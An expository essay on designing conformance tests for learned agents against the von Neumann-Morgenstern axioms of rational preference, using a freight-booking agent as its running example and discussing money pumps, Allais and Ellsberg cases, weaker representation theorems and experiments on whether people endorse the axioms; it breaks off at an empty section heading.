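# Testing learned agents against axioms of rational preference

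## What the preference axioms say and what a conformance test is

Decision theory studies how agents choose or ought to choose. Its best-known conditions for consistent preferences are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, called the vNM axioms after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Economists and philosophers have mostly applied these axioms to people, but they can also serve as a specification, a document that engineers check a product against to decide whether it passes or fails. Here the product is a learned agent, a system whose choices come from training and not from a utility function that someone wrote down. No published standard of this kind seems to exist, so anyone who wants to test a learned agent for rational preference has to design one first, which takes some knowledge of decision theory and of how software engineers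 test for conformance.

An example will help with both. A company trains an agent to book freight. The agent reads offers from carriers and picks one for each shipment, and a shipment can end in three ways: on time, late or lost. The training data were past bookings by the company's dispatchers. Nobody ever told the agent how much worse a lost shipment is than a late one. (All figures for this agent are illustrations, not data.)

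### Lotteries and mixtures

A carrier cannot promise an outcome, only chances of outcomes. Decision theorists use the word lottery for a list of outcomes with the probability of each. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives the usual formal version: a lottery p is a function that assigns every outcome x a number p(x), where no number is negative and the numbers sum to 1. With the outcomes always in the order (on time, late, lost), suppose that the agent has three offers:

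- air: (0.9, 0, 0.1)
- rail: (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- sea: (0.2, 0.8, 0)

A certain outcome is a lottery too. "Late for sure" is (0, 1, 0).

Lotteries combine into mixtures. The mixture of p and q with weight α, where α lies between 0 and 1, gives each outcome the probability

> mix(p, q, α)(x) = α · p(x) + (1 − α) · q(x).

Suppose a broker hands the load to the air carrier with probability 0.6 and to the rail carrier with probability 0.4. The chance of arriving on time is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The chance of arriving late is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the chance of loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The three numbers sum to 1, so the broker's offer (0.74, 0.20, 0.06) is itself a lottery.

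This arithmetic assumes that the broker's two-stage offer is equivalent to a single carrier with chances (0.74, 0.20, 0.06). On Li's definition they are the same lottery, so an agent cannot rank one above the other. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the assumption explicitly as a fifth condition, reduction of compound lotteries, under which an agent is indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same rewards with the same final probabilities. A trained agent that reads the offers as two different texts may well treat them differently, and whoever writes the standard has to decide whether that counts against the agent.

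### The four axioms

The axioms are about a relation ≿ between lotteries, where p ≿ q means that, for the agent, p is at least as good as q. The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≿ q but not q ≿ p. It is indifferent between them, written p ∼ q, when both p ≿ q and q ≿ p.

**Completeness** requires that, for all lotteries p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. Given the air offer and the rail offer, the freight agent must rank air higher, rank rail higher, or rank them equally. It violates the axiom if it has no ranking of the two, perhaps because its training never settled how a 10% chance of loss compares with a 50% chance of delay. Having no ranking differs from ranking them equally, though the two can look alike to an outside observer.

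**Transitivity.** If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. If air is at least as good as rail and rail is at least as good as sea, then air is at least as good as sea. An agent that strictly prefers air to rail, rail to sea, and sea to air violates transitivity.

**Continuity.** If p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then there are weights α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

> mix(p, r, α) ≻ q and q ≻ mix(p, r, β).

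Let p be "on time for sure", q "late for sure" and r "lost for sure", and suppose the agent ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Continuity requires that the agent risk loss for an otherwise punctual delivery if the chance of loss is small enough, and take the sure delay if that chance is large enough. An agent that would take the sure delay over any chance of loss, even one in a billion, violates the axiom.

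**Independence.** For all lotteries p, q and r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1,

> p ≿ q if and only if mix(p, r, α) ≿ mix(q, r, α).

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a strike, and in a strike the load goes by sea whatever the agent booked. The air booking is then mix(air, sea, 0.8), or (0.76, 0.16, 0.08), and the rail booking is mix(rail, sea, 0.8), or (0.44, 0.56, 0). An agent that prefers air to rail when there is no chance of a strike must still prefer the air booking when there is one, since what happens in a strike is the same either way. People break this axiom in certain choices, and theorists dispute it more than the other axioms.

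The words "if and only if" in the independence axiom are easy to omit, but the axiom is too weak without them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states only the left-to-right direction, that if p ≿ q, then the mixture with p is at least as good as the mixture with q. Suppose a simpler agent has only the outcomes "on time" and "lost", ranks certain loss below everything else, and is indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of arriving on time. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the one-way independence condition. They also satisfy continuity trivially, because the agent never ranks three lotteries strictly one above another. The agent would therefore pass under a standard that used the one-way form. Yet it is indifferent between certain delivery and a 1% chance of delivery while preferring both to certain loss, and no assignment of utilities gives that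 pattern. The agent violates the two-way form because it is not indifferent between "on time for sure" and "lost for sure", but becomes indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "on time for sure". Li gets a condition of the same strength from two clauses, one that carries strict preference over to mixtures and another that carries indifference over.

### The theorem, and what it leaves open

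Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when one can describe them as maximizing some function. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

> p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

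A utility function is constructed from an agent's preferences, and a tester can estimate one in much the same way. Suppose the freight agent ranks on time above late and late above lost. The tester can set u(on time) = 1 and u(lost) = 0, since the scale and zero are arbitrary. To find u(late), the tester compares "late for sure" with gambles between on time and lost, varying the probability until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of arriving on time, then u(late) = 0.7.

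The rail offer has a 0.5 chance of on time and a 0.5 chance of late. Independence lets us replace "late" with the gamble the agent considers equally good, which gives rail a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of on time and a 0.15 chance of lost. Air already has a 0.9 chance of on time and a 0.1 chance of lost. Both gambles now involve only the best and worst outcomes, so the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of the best, which is air. The expected utilities are 0.9 for air and 0.85 for rail.

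The proof in the other direction is shorter. An agent that ranks lotteries by a single number has complete and transitive preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and their ordering is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of mix(p, r, α) is α times that of p plus (1 − α) times that of r. When two lotteries are each mixed with r in this way, the r term cancels and the difference between them is multiplied by α, so their order doesn't change. In the strike example, the gap between air and rail shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, but the preference stays the same.

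Changing the scale and zero of the utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences. With utilities of 50, 20 and −50 in place of 1, 0.7 and 0, air scores 40 and rail 35, so air still wins. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in unit and zero but describe the same heat. The relative spacing of the utilities also stays the same, and for this agent late is still seven tenths of the way from lost to on time. Choices among sure outcomes can reveal only the order of the utilities, and early twentieth-century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that order was all there was to utility. Preferences among lotteries reveal the spacing as well.

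Two things do not follow from the theorem, and a tester could easily assume either of them.

The axioms don't determine whether an agent should prefer air or rail. Another agent, which assigns a late shipment a utility of 0.9, gives rail an expected utility of 0.95 and prefers it to air. Both agents satisfy every axiom, as does an agent that reliably prefers lost shipments to punctual ones. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together, so no single choice between two different lotteries can violate them without further assumptions about what the agent values.

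The theorem describes an agent's preferences, not the mechanism that produces them, so a conforming agent need not have a utility function stored inside it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* traces its subject to attempts at "an exact description" of how the individual pursues a maximum of utility. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, similarly says that the preferences must be "representable" as maximizing an expectation. Three conforming freight agents could rank all lotteries identically even if one multiplies probabilities by utilities from a stored table, another looks up its answers in a long list, and the third is a neural network with nothing in its weights identifiable as the number 0.7. The theorem applies equally to all three, because each behaves *as if* it maximized the expectation of u. Conversely, an agent with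 a correct table of utilities may violate the axioms if there is a bug in its multiplication.

Although utility is defined only as whatever fits an agent's preferences, not every agent acts as if it maximizes utility, because the construction can fail. It requires a point of indifference between "late for sure" and some gamble, and an agent that refuses any chance of loss has no such point. Cyclic preferences make it fail earlier, because there is then no best and worst outcome to start from. The axioms hold exactly when the construction succeeds, so they have enough content to serve as a specification.

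### Testing for conformance

Makers of communication software have long had to test whether a system meets a specification when they cannot, or are not allowed to, look inside it. For example, if two firms write programs that will exchange messages under the same protocol, each program has to be checked against the protocol before the two are connected. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), the first part of an international standard on such testing, supplies the vocabulary. A specification is made up of conformance requirements. An implementation under test is run through test cases, each with a purpose that focuses on one requirement or a few related ones, and the verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, uses the same three verdicts.

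A system conforms if its external behaviour meets the requirements, however oddly it is built, which fits the "as if" reading of the theorem well. Conformance testing does not assess performance, robustness or reliability, so the freight agent that prefers lost shipments could conform even though a company would be foolish to use it.

ISO/IEC defines a fail as an outcome that demonstrates nonconformance with a requirement or contains an event that the specification rules out, whereas a pass only "gives evidence of conformance". An inconclusive verdict covers outcomes that support neither. A pass is only evidence because, according to the standard's introduction, testing can detect errors but cannot show their absence, and exhaustive testing is impractical for most protocols on both technical and economic grounds.

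Tretmans (1996), in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, makes this exact. Write "i conforms to s" when implementation i meets specification s, and let T be a test suite, which is a set of test cases. Then:

- T is **sound** if, for every i, i conforms to s implies that i passes T. A sound test never fails a conforming system.
- T is **exhaustive** if, for every i, i passes T implies that i conforms to s. An exhaustive test fails every system that does not conform.
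- T is **complete** if it is both.

A useful test must be both sound and exhaustive, since a test that passes every agent is sound and a test that fails every agent is exhaustive. For the freight agent, a test that failed any agent for choosing rail over air would be unsound, because the axioms allow that choice. A test that checked only for a cycle among air, rail and sea would not be exhaustive, because it would pass an agent whose only cycle involved other carriers.

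Tretmans writes that in almost all practical cases a complete test suite would have to be infinitely large, so testers settle for soundness. A complete suite for the vNM axioms would have to be infinite because each axiom begins with "for all lotteries", and even three outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries. For any finite list of questions, there could be an agent that answers all of them like a perfect expected-utility maximizer but reveals cyclic preferences when asked a question that is not on the list.

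There are exceptions, but they all require assumptions. Van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018) construct finite suites guaranteed to detect every faulty system, provided that the system has no more than a known number of internal states and that the test runs are fair. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows that a finite and complete suite is possible for a standard notion of conformance, given certain assumptions and a predetermined list of the faulty systems to be ruled out. It is hard to imagine a useful bound on the internal states of a large neural network, but limiting the questions is more realistic. If the standard covers only freight offers whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possible lotteries and 2,145 pairs of them. A tester could put every pair to the agent and would detect any strict cycle among those lotteries, so long as each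 answer revealed a fixed preference. With multiples of 0.01, there are 5,151 lotteries and more than 13 million pairs.

Even a single test may need many runs. In one of Tretmans's examples, a candy machine takes a shilling and then either supplies liquorice or moves, by an internal step hidden from the customer, into a state where it offers only chocolate. A test case that inserts a shilling and tries to get liquorice succeeds in some runs and gets stuck in others. On Tretmans's definition, a system passes a test case only if *every possible* run ends in a pass, so the machine fails, even though a tester who tried it once might have seen it succeed. To be certain of a pass, a tester would in theory have to repeat the test infinitely many times.

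This is common in learned systems. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) propose checking an opaque learning system against a policy by querying it, and they note that its outputs may change over time even for identical inputs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which covers vehicles, drones and robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that stochastic and opaque behaviour undermines software engineers' usual reliance on explicit specifications and predictable interfaces. They still recommend conformance-based testing that includes formal specifications.

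The vNM axioms are at least explicit, but they are an unusual kind of specification. Aler Tubella and colleagues give an example policy for a film recommender, which requires the recommendations to span at least ten genres when the input is an independently produced action film by a female director. One input and one output are enough to show a breach of that policy. A breach of transitivity, however, is a pattern across several answers, at least three in the case of a cycle, each of which is acceptable by itself.

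### Behaviour is not yet preference

A more serious difficulty is that the axioms are about ≿, which nobody observes. Someone testing a protocol can observe the messages it governs, but someone testing an agent against the axioms has only a record that the agent picked air.

Tretmans faces a milder version of this problem. Formal reasoning applies to models, not to physical devices, so he assumes that every real implementation has some formal model, unknown to the tester, that behaves the same way. He calls this assumption the test hypothesis. A test of rational preference must also assume that some preference relation underlies the choices and, more problematically, that the choices reveal it in a specified way.

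*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two things that "the agent prefers p to q" might mean. One is a disposition to choose p if offered the choice. The other is a ranking of p above q in light of what the agent now believes and wants. The disposition can differ from the ranking. An indifferent agent still has to pick something, so choices alone do not separate p ≻ q from p ∼ q. An agent may misunderstand the options, as when the freight agent misreads a carrier's loss rate and so compares different lotteries from the ones offered. Offering a choice can also change the agent's beliefs, as when two carriers both quote a 30% chance of loss, which is evidence that something has gone wrong on the route. Defining preference by the choices an agent has actually made does not help, because most agents never face most pairs of lotteries, and completeness would then fail for everyone.

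Suppose the freight agent picks air over rail, rail over sea, and sea over air. If each choice expresses a strict preference, the agent has violated transitivity. If it is indifferent among all three and takes whichever offer comes first in the message, it has violated nothing. It may also have misread the sea offer, or its answers may be partly random, so that another run would have gone the other way. A fail verdict is supposed to demonstrate nonconformance, but these three choices do so only under an assumption about how the agent's choices relate to its preferences, which the axioms do not supply.

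## Deciding which axioms the standard should require

Suppose the freight agent does strictly prefer air to rail, rail to sea, and sea to air, and a tester fails it for the cycle. The company that built the agent could fairly object that the agent still books a carrier for every shipment, and ask what harm the cycle does. The standard's writers need an answer to that objection for every axiom they include. The usual answer is that an agent that violates the axioms will, in some situations, pay money and get nothing in return. This argument is convincing for cycles but less so for the other violations.

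### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. For example, the freight agent could be exploited this way if it preferred sea to air, rail to sea, and air to rail, and would pay $20 for each swap. Starting with the agent's air booking, a broker could exchange it for a sea booking, then a rail booking, then the original air booking, charging $20 each time. The agent would have spent $60 to end up with the same booking, and the broker could repeat the trades.

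The argument assumes that an agent with a strict preference will pay at least a small amount to get the option it prefers. It would also work with one cent instead of $20.

Gustafsson (2022) tells a similar story in *Money-Pump Arguments*, about a dean who sells a professor three job contracts in turn, and then raises the objection that the victim could foresee being exploited. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can use backward induction, predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. The freight agent would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with air and $60 in fees. It would rather stop at sea with $20 in fees, so it makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with something it likes better than what it had.

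A different set of offers works even against an agent with foresight. The agent again holds air, and the broker announces these offers in advance:

1. Pay $20 and keep air. The offers then end.
2. Otherwise, swap air for rail at no charge. The offers then end.
3. Otherwise, swap air for sea at no charge.

The agent could keep air for free by refusing every offer, but it would accept the third because it prefers sea to air. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with sea, so it would accept that offer to get rail, which it prefers. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with rail, and it prefers air even at a cost of $20, so it pays $20 for the air booking it already holds. By extending the series, Gustafsson raises the loss above $1,000,000. The payment is sensible given the agent's preferences. The fault is that those preferences form a cycle, which prevents the agent from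 relying on itself to refuse the later offers.

Gustafsson argues that if preferences would force this kind of loss in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He does not claim that such brokers are common. The buyer of a freight agent will care more about situations that might actually arise, and there is some evidence that language models are vulnerable. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observed in 2025 that money pumps can directly exploit large language models' intransitive preference orderings, and that Dutch books can directly exploit their inconsistent probability estimates. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that guarantees a loss to the party that accepts it.

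Transitivity also rules out some patterns that contain no strict cycle. An agent might treat a 1.0% loss rate as no different from 1.1%, and 1.1% as no different from 1.2%, yet prefer 1.0% to 1.2%. Gustafsson adds fees of slightly different sizes to such options, which turns the indifferences into strict preferences and produces a cycle. The argument assumes that any fee, however small, breaks a tie.

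### Agents that cannot rank everything

An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain when one option becomes slightly more expensive. Say the freight agent has a gap between air and rail, and still has it when air costs $20 more. A broker offers to swap its air booking for rail, and then to swap rail back for air at a charge of $20. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and lose $20.

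Nothing forces it to accept both, however, and Gustafsson concedes that this makes a poor scheme for the broker, who may only end up exchanging one booking for another. He therefore constructs a stronger version. With freight bookings, the broker would announce four offers:

1. Pay $10 and keep air. The offers then end.
2. Otherwise, pay $20 and keep air. The offers then end.
3. Otherwise, swap air for rail at no charge. The offers then end.
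4. Otherwise, swap air for rail and pay $10.

Under its precautionary rule, the agent does not pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything it prefers. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third could leave it with rail minus $10, which is worse than rail, and could not get it anything it prefers to rail. It would therefore accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between air minus $20 and rail, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with air minus $20, which is worse than air minus $10, and could not get it anything it prefers to air minus $10. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $10 for a booking it already holds.

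Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that, contrary to what writers on AI safety have often claimed, none of the theorems they cite proves that agents are liable to choose strategies worse by their own lights than some alternative unless their behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a representation, but it is not about losses. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem rules out policies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money pumps connect preferences to losses, but only under assumptions that one can reject.

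Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with gaps will ignore what it has already given up. The agent could instead adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. In the two-swap scheme, an agent that has given up air for rail will then refuse to pay $20 to get air back. In the four-offer scheme, it can safely refuse to pay $10, because it knows that it will then refuse to pay $20. If it then turns down the free swap to rail, it will also refuse the swap that costs $10. It ends up with air or rail and pays nothing.

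The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down air to reach a choice between two other options, and the policy excludes one of them because it is worse than air. Taking the other would go against the agent's preferences only if it were worse than the excluded option. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than air, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down air to reach them.

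Gustafsson discusses a closely related policy: sticking to a plan as long as one does not prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. Once free air is no longer available, its loss is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in then choosing air minus $20 over rail when the agent prefers neither to the other. This does not seem to me a full answer here, because a standard need not settle whether an agent *must* follow the policy.

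If an agent can avoid a loss without changing its preferences or acting against them, the loss is a weak reason to fail the agent for having those preferences, even if the agent doesn't actually avoid it.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title wrong and asks for a more compelling case against completeness. The disagreement over the title is partly about terminology, since some people use "coherence theorem" for any result that links sensible behaviour to a utility function. The request for a better case is fair, because Thornley's policy shows only that gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off.

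The policy also requires memory. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the arguments leave agents unable to commit to a plan, and calls this very restrictive. Some software may really be restricted in this way. A freight agent that starts afresh with every message has no record of what it turned down, so it cannot follow the policy, but the same model with a log of past offers can. A standard that omits completeness could therefore require an agent that knows a sequence of offers in advance not to end up with something worse than an option it refused.

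Omitting completeness affects the other axioms too. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. That is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson also has money pumps that don't assume completeness. One is against strict cycles, and another supports a weak form of independence, which forbids an agent to prefer p to q but prefer the mixture with q to the same mixture with p. These arguments can still justify both prohibitions in a standard that omits completeness.

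### The Allais case against independence

The economist Maurice Allais put forward the best-known objection to independence. It involves four lotteries, whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, but no utility function gives both preferences. The first preference requires that 0.11·u($1M) be greater than 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0), after subtracting the 89% chance of $1M that L1 and L2 share. The second requires the opposite inequality, after subtracting the 89% chance of $0 that L3 and L4 share.

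The choices are not obviously foolish. L1 guarantees a prize, and a person may value that highly. With L3 and L4, the person will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize. On this view, how much a 1% chance of nothing matters depends on the rest of the lottery, which the independence axiom does not allow.

Gustafsson replies with more pumps, and the simplest applies here if the person also prefers $1M for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5M. Suppose she holds L4 as a ticket that gives her a 10/11 chance of $5M with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise. A seller lets her pay a small fee now to keep the ticket as it is. If she doesn't pay and the 11% event occurs, he will offer her $1M in exchange for her gamble. She knows that she would accept, so not paying amounts to holding L3. She prefers L4 minus the fee to L3, so she pays. But she could have had L4 for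 free by refusing both offers. A more elaborate pump works without the extra preference.

She could escape the pump by resolving now to refuse the $1M later, but she would have to follow through when she prefers to take the money. Under Thornley's policy, an agent with incomplete preferences never has to act against its current preferences in this way, so the pump against Allais preferences is harder to escape. If she changes her preferences instead, Gustafsson takes that as support for his argument, because her original preferences exposed her to the pump.

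But the argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and a defender of Allais can reject that. Someone who cares about the risk of a lottery as a whole may think it matters that the $1M was once part of a ticket with an 89% chance of nothing. That person would find the assumption about as controversial as independence.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg's standard example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assign probabilities to the colours, the first preference implies that they consider red more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse.

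One argument for these preferences is that the evidence for the two bets differs. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and a single number for black leaves out that range. Similarly, a freight agent might have ten years of records for one carrier and only a guess about another, and a cautious company might want it to treat a recorded 2% loss rate differently from a guessed one. But Gustafsson argues that his more elaborate money pump works on Ellsberg's preferences as well as on Allais's.

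The vNM axioms apply to lotteries whose probabilities are given, so the standard needs to address ambiguity aversion only if it also covers offers with unknown probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, lists incomplete preferences and sensitivity to ambiguity among the reasons for caution about expected utility as a final theory of rational choice. He still considers it a useful reference point, provided evaluators state which standard they are using.

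### Weaker standards

Dropping an axiom need not leave a standard with nothing to test. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a fuller representation theorem in 2004. In their version the agent has a set U of utility functions instead of just one, and

> p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

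Suppose the freight agent's set includes every function with u(on time) = 1, u(lost) = 0 and u(late) between 0.6 and 0.9. Air has an expected utility of 0.9 under all of them. Rail ranges from 0.8 to 0.95, so the agent has a gap between air and rail. Sea ranges from 0.68 to 0.92, which overlaps with rail's range, but rail has a higher expected utility than sea under every function in the set. The agent must therefore rank rail above sea, though it need not rank either against air.

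Aumann's representation is looser. It uses one utility function that assigns higher expected utility to whichever option the agent strictly prefers, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. For example, air could score higher than rail even though the agent has a preferential gap between them.

For unknown probabilities, the best-known alternative is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. The agent has one utility function but a set C of probability distributions, and it values an option f by its worst expected utility:

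> V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world. In Ellsberg's example, let C contain every proportion of black and yellow balls, and let $100 have a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. The bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, since there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3, and "red or yellow" only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. These are the preferences that many people have.

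The theory keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, but requires independence only for mixtures with a constant option, which gives the same result in every state. When all probabilities are known, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility, so it rules out Allais preferences. A standard that permits them must also weaken independence for known probabilities. It could still require first-order stochastic dominance, under which an agent never chooses a lottery if another is at least as likely to exceed each prize level and more likely to exceed some.

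### Asking people which axioms they want

Another way to justify an axiom is to find out whether people want their own choices to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The subjects first considered 18 rules, which the experimenters illustrated with coloured circles. Six were axioms, including transitivity and independence; six were the opposites of those axioms; and six were meaningless distractors. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it determine their choices. If a subject chose A over B and B over C, accepting transitivity would give her A in the choice between A and C, while accepting the opposite rule would give her C. These decisions could affect her payment.

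The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had selected as likely to produce violations. Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. She could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, about 85% of subjects accepted the axioms, and about 10% accepted their opposites. The acceptance rate was 83% for both transitivity and independence. But 43% of those who accepted transitivity and 75% of those who accepted independence violated the axiom at least once. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, subjects changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that subjects changed as mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

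Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found less support for the independence axiom. Subjects revised their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. The independence axiom showed no such difference. In an online experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran on that axiom alone, subjects changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit the axiom and also 31% to fit its opposite, which suggests that some people will follow whatever rule they are shown. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 participants, on irrelevant alternatives only, and confirmed the original findings with smaller effects.

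*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) suggests that violations of the more complex axioms are harder to recognize. People may also break independence on purpose, in which case, the paper notes, expected utility may not be an adequate normative standard. Under either explanation, the experiments support transitivity better than independence. They provide no evidence about completeness or continuity, which were not among the six axioms tested.

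### Continuity and terrible aims

A night run can end in three ways: on time, late, or in a crash that kills the driver. An agent that ranks the outcomes in that order and will not accept any chance of a fatal crash to avoid a delay violates continuity.

Gustafsson has only "almost" a money pump against such an agent. Suppose it would rather pay $500 for a punctual run with no risk of a crash than arrive late. Since it ranks arriving late above any run with a risk of a crash, it will also pay $500 to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion risk. A seller can therefore collect the full $500 for a service that is almost worthless. But the agent does get something for its money, and Gustafsson grants that a rule against such payments may be less plausible than a rule against paying for what one could keep for free. A company may well want an agent with absolute prohibitions. The requirement would also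 be hard to word, because no finite set of questions could expose the violation.

Consider an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to arriving on time, 0.1 to arriving late and 0 to the driver's death. Suppose it must choose between a certain delay and a run that will either arrive on time or kill the driver. It sends the driver whenever the chance of death is below 90%. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms, and no money pump works on it. This agent would pass a test of the vNM axioms, while the agent that refuses to risk the driver's life for punctuality would fail.

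No set of axioms from this list would exclude the reckless agent. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility even if its beliefs and utilities are both "terrible". He cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger language models largely satisfied expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. A company that wants to know whether an agent will endanger drivers has to test for that separately.

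The table gives the main considerations for each axiom. Independence has two rows because a standard can require it for known probabilities and relax it for unknown ones.

| Axiom | Reason to require it | Reason to omit it | Who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An agent with gaps may pay for what it could keep for free, especially if it has no memory | An agent with memory and foresight can avoid the loss without changing its preferences | An agent that ranks rail above sea but cannot rank either against air |
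| Transitivity | Strict cycles cost money even with foresight, and people tend to correct their own violations | Differences too small to matter one at a time can add up | An agent that ignores each 0.1-point rise in the loss rate but not a larger one; also an agent with a strict cycle, unless the standard forbids cycles separately |
| Continuity | Violators pay a fixed sum to remove a vanishingly small risk | Some companies want absolute prohibitions | An agent that accepts no risk of death to avoid a delay |
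| Independence, known probabilities | Violators can pay to prevent a later choice that they could simply refuse | The risk of the whole lottery may matter | An agent with Allais preferences |
| Independence, unknown probabilities | The same pump applies, and no single set of probabilities fits the choices | A well-supported probability may deserve more weight than a guess | An agent that maximizes its worst expected utility |

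## Fixing the options and the agent to be tested

Before anyone can test an agent against the chosen axioms, the standard's writers have to specify the options and exactly which agent is choosing. Describing the options is harder, because a defender with enough freedom in how to describe them can make any behaviour fit the axioms.

Suppose a shopper wants fruit that will keep for a week. She trades some oranges for a packet of grapes and, a few minutes later, trades grapes for oranges. Each time, she gives up fruit that is about to spoil, so she prefers fresher fruit throughout. An onlooker who notices only the kinds of fruit has the wrong list of outcomes, and might conclude that her preferences are unstable and that a dealer could use them to take all her money.

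The company could defend the freight agent's cycle in the same way. Perhaps the agent ranks "sea, having turned down air" above air and "sea, having turned down rail" below rail. If the two sea options are different outcomes, there is no cycle.

### Every policy maximizes something

This defence works for any behaviour at all. Let a history be a complete record of what an agent observes and does, and let π be the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action at each point. Define a utility function on histories:

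> u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to produce a history with utility 1, and no other policy can do better, so the agent maximizes expected utility whatever π is. Even the agent that pays $60 to end up with the air booking it started with is a maximizer, because u assigns 1 to the history in which it pays. Rohin Shah used this construction in a 2018 Alignment Forum post to argue that finding a utility function that fits an agent does not show that the agent pursues goals, since such a function exists for every agent.

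*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler case. The paper is about how a person can check whether a robot's behaviour is optimal under the person's own reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. If the reward is zero everywhere, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal. In vNM terms, an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries satisfies every axiom, and any choices are compatible with its preferences.

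A tester can rule out universal indifference by attaching a fee to one of the options. An agent that pays $20 for a swap is not indifferent, provided it prefers more money to less. To rule out the custom-built utility function, the tester must limit what u can depend on. Brown and colleagues impose such a limit. They prove that a short test can establish whether a robot's values exactly match a person's, but they assume that the robot is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features, which the person's reward also uses.

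### Publishing the outcomes in advance

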